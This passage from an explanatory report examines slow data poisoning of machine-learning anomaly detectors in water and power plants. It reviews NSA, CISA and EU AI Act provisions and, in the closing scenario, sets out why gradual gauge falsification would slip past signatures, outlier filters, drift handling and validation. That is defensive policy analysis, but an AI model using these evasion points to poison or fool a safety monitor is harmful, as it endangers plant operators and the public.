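Cases may also have occurred without anyone identifying them. Dragos's summary contains several figures on how well industrial companies recognise intrusions of any kind:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Incident investigations that began with operational problems the owner could not explain | 30% |
| Organisations without clear criteria for when such problems call for a security investigation | 82% |
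| Assessments that found adequate monitoring of the industrial network | 46% |
| Practice exercises that revealed weakened detection | 88% |

These figures come from Dragos's work for clients, who are not a random sample of plants, since companies that call in investigators already have a problem. But 46% is well above both of Dragos's estimates for industrial networks in general, so its clients may be better monitored than most, and the average plant could do worse.

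Missing records can make an investigation impossible. Help Net Security describes a break-in at a US utility in May 2025, in which intruders stole login details and used them to move through the network. The neighbouring networks had recorded too little for investigators to tell whether the intruders had moved towards the industrial systems. With so few records, investigators would have little hope of finding out whether someone had changed a sensor's readings by half a centimetre a week.

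Better network monitoring might reveal the intruder, but without the model's earlier versions and training records, investigators could easily mistake the results of poisoning for something else. If a tank overflowed because a poisoned detector had accepted a false level reading, they might find the false reading, record an ordinary sensor attack, and blame the missed alarm on a poor detector.

The lack of public cases is evidence against widespread slow poisoning only if operators have a reasonable chance of recognising it, and Dragos's figures give little reason to assume that they do. Suppose each case had a one-in-ten chance of being recognised and published, independent of the others. If ten cases had occurred, the chance that none became public would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 50 cases, it would be about 0.5%. The one-in-ten rate is only an assumption, and at a rate of one in a hundred,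 the chance that none of the 50 cases became public would be about 60%.

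## What do official guidance and law ask of operators?

Governments have begun to address slow poisoning, although no case has been confirmed in a plant. Security agencies in the United States and partner countries published two sets of voluntary advice on AI in 2025. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for infrastructure begin only in December 2027 and cover a limited range of systems.

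### Advice on protecting training data

The first set of advice, *AI Data Security*, came out in May 2025. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies ask operators to record where their training data comes from and how it moves through the system. The record should be a signed ledger that people can add to but not alter, so that nobody can change the data unnoticed. Operators should also store a hash of each dataset (a short code that changes if the data does), and anyone who revises a dataset should sign the revision. Before each training run, engineers should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database.

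As with any signed records, these steps would expose edits to the historian's files but not a falsified gauge.

The agencies recommend countering deliberate corruption by removing statistically unusual records, cleaning the data before every round of training, and combining the outputs of several models. They also suggest adding more clean data, but note that this works only if there are few poisoned examples. A gauge that gives a slightly false reading every second produces many poisoned examples, none of which looks unusual.

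One recommendation about public datasets is more relevant to slow poisoning. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its content at known times, so an adversary can edit a page just before a snapshot and get the change into other people's training data. The agencies advise freezing edits until reviewers have checked them, and they recommend any reasonable method that forces an adversary to control the data for longer. A plant can do this by delaying training on new records, but the delay helps only if someone finds the intruder in the meantime.

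The advice on drift could be harmful if operators applied it too literally. The agencies consider it crucial to distinguish drift from poisoning, and they suggest that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This may well be right, since pumps wear out more often than intruders falsify gauges. But an operator who used it as a rule would mistake every slow attack for drift. The agencies' remedies for drift include regular retraining on the latest data, which during a slow attack would train the next model on false readings.

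The guidance is voluntary. In the accompanying announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only "encouraged" infrastructure operators to review the guidance.

### Advice on using AI in plants

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

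The agencies advise operators to check first whether an established technology would meet their needs, because AI makes a plant more complex and can give intruders new ways in. In a fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before choosing a system, it sets targets, such as 25% less downtime, and requires false alarms to be rare. The agencies conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants.

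People remain responsible for safety. Operators should limit how far AI controls equipment without human involvement, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. A safety limit or a reading from another sensor should prompt a person to step in if a model changes the control logic. Staff should practise checking the model's output by other means, such as temperature sensors or their own senses, and keep the skills to run equipment without AI.

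Operators should decide in advance how far a model's performance may fall before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Their safety procedures and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the model. Contracts with suppliers should specify when AI features can be turned off and let the operator decide whether to do so.

The principles mention data poisoning only briefly, but two of their recommendations could help against slow poisoning. The agencies advise operators to maintain a "known good state", so that they know when to restore a system from a backup. An operator who includes a trusted earlier version of the detector in that state can use it as a reference model. The agencies also suggest monitoring a model's output with statistical process control, the family of methods that includes the cumulative sum. However, their example is a check for outliers,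 which can miss a small, persistent shift.

These principles are also voluntary, according to their disclaimer. They leave existing obligations in place, such as the cybersecurity standards that bind large North American power companies.

### Water utilities and calls for binding US rules

A day after the principles came out, WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, passed them on to its members in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025).

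In October 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition asked CISA for mandatory rules, citing recent cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. According to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026), the proposal covers only equipment owned by federal agencies, so it would not bind a city's water utility. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, or should never have been connected to the internet. Rules against such weaknesses would not address training data directly, but they would make it harder for attackers to reach a gauge or a historian.

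The following month, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The IT Nerd reports that they include stronger security requirements for suppliers, protection for old equipment that nobody can patch, and more funding for operators with few resources. The recommendations create no duties.

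### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets strict requirements for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Its rule on poisoning, in *Article 15* (European Commission), requires these systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. The rule does not distinguish between fast and slow poisoning, prescribe particular measures, or specify how much poisoning a system must withstand.

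Article 15 has a separate rule for systems that continue to learn after they enter service. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the input for future operations. The Act calls this a feedback loop. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such loops can change the data a model receives. For example, a model's electricity forecast can cause a shortage, and the model then learns from the reduced consumption.

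A plant detector has a similar loop if its alarms determine which records go into the next training set. Slow poisoning works through that loop, so this rule comes closer to addressing the problem than anything in the voluntary advice. But it is uncertain whether regulators will regard a detector that has learned to accept false tank levels as "biased".

Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as one possible way to make a system robust, so it does not strictly require them.

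These duties concern system design, so they fall mainly on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. A plant that buys a high-risk system has lighter duties, although Article 26 requires it to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A plant that builds its own system is also the provider.

### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples, though it still calls the underlying guidelines a draft.

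| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Pressure sensors in monitoring systems, prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicting pipeline maintenance, where separate safety systems exist |
| Heating | No example given | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdowns | Forecasting demand, monitoring networks for cyberattacks, warning of outages as one of several precautions |

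The Commission's list classifies anomaly detection in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions, but not if it only gives a human operator more information to check, though many tools fit both descriptions.

The exclusion of cybersecurity tools matters most for poisoning. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports the same exclusion in the draft guidelines. A detector that a water plant uses only to find attacks is therefore probably exempt from Article 15. Most poisoning experiments on plants studied this kind of detector. The same detector would probably be covered if its provider also intended it to warn of dangerous water pressure.

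The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, supports an argument for wider coverage. Its new definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A poisoned detector that raises no alarm while a chemical tank overflows might meet that definition. The duties do not apply yet, so this question is still open.

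Learned controllers are also hard to classify. Recital 55 describes safety components as unnecessary for the infrastructure to function, but a plant needs its main controller to function. However, a failure of that controller could endanger people.

Demand forecasts are excluded even though a poisoned forecast could lead a utility to disconnect customers. The European Commission accepts that a fault in a similar tool, which forecasts grid imbalances, could affect the grid's stability, but it sees no direct link between the tool and the harm.

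### When the duties begin

The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply with them were late.

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |

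Machinery is now regulated separately. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

A system already in service when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The European Union does not specify in the amendment whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, a private water company could install a high-risk detector in November 2027 and retrain it every month for years without having to meet Article 15.

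Under the amendment, providers can also satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements for a high-risk system by meeting certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The cybersecurity requirements include the rule on poisoning but apparently not the one on feedback loops, which is a robustness requirement.

### A detector retrained every month

The table shows what each text would require or recommend if the water plant retrained its detector monthly and the detector counted as high-risk under EU law.

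| | NSA data guidance | CISA principles | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | A signed history of the data's origin and every change | The model's inputs and outputs, with times | Technical documentation, a monitoring plan and automatic logs |
| Checks | Verify and clean the data before training, then validate the model | Test the model in simulation, then monitor it for drift and manipulation | Measures against poisoning and feedback loops, chosen by the provider |
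| Fallback | Abort training and audit the data if the certificate check fails | Return to conventional or manual control below a set level of performance | A backup or fail-safe plan is optional under Article 15 |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding from 2 December 2027 for new systems |

Suppose an intruder makes the level gauge read one centimetre lower each month for a year. The signatures are valid because nobody has altered the stored records. The filter flags nothing because a one-centimetre change is well within the tank's normal variation. If the test records come from the same gauge, the new model passes validation too. An operator who noticed the trend and judged it by its speed would probably call it drift and retrain as usual.

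The fallback in the CISA principles depends on how the plant measures performance. A score calculated from the false readings would stay high, and the plant would keep using the model. An independent gauge would show a growing gap between its readings and the false ones, which could prompt the operator to switch to manual control.

Under the AI Act, the provider would have to show what it had done to prevent such poisoning. But if the plant kept its logs for only the six-month minimum, investigators at the end of the year-long attack would have no logs from its first half.

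Neither set of advice explicitly calls for the operator to compare each new model with a fixed reference model, and neither does Article 15. By the end of the year, this comparison would reveal the full shift of about 12 centimetres.
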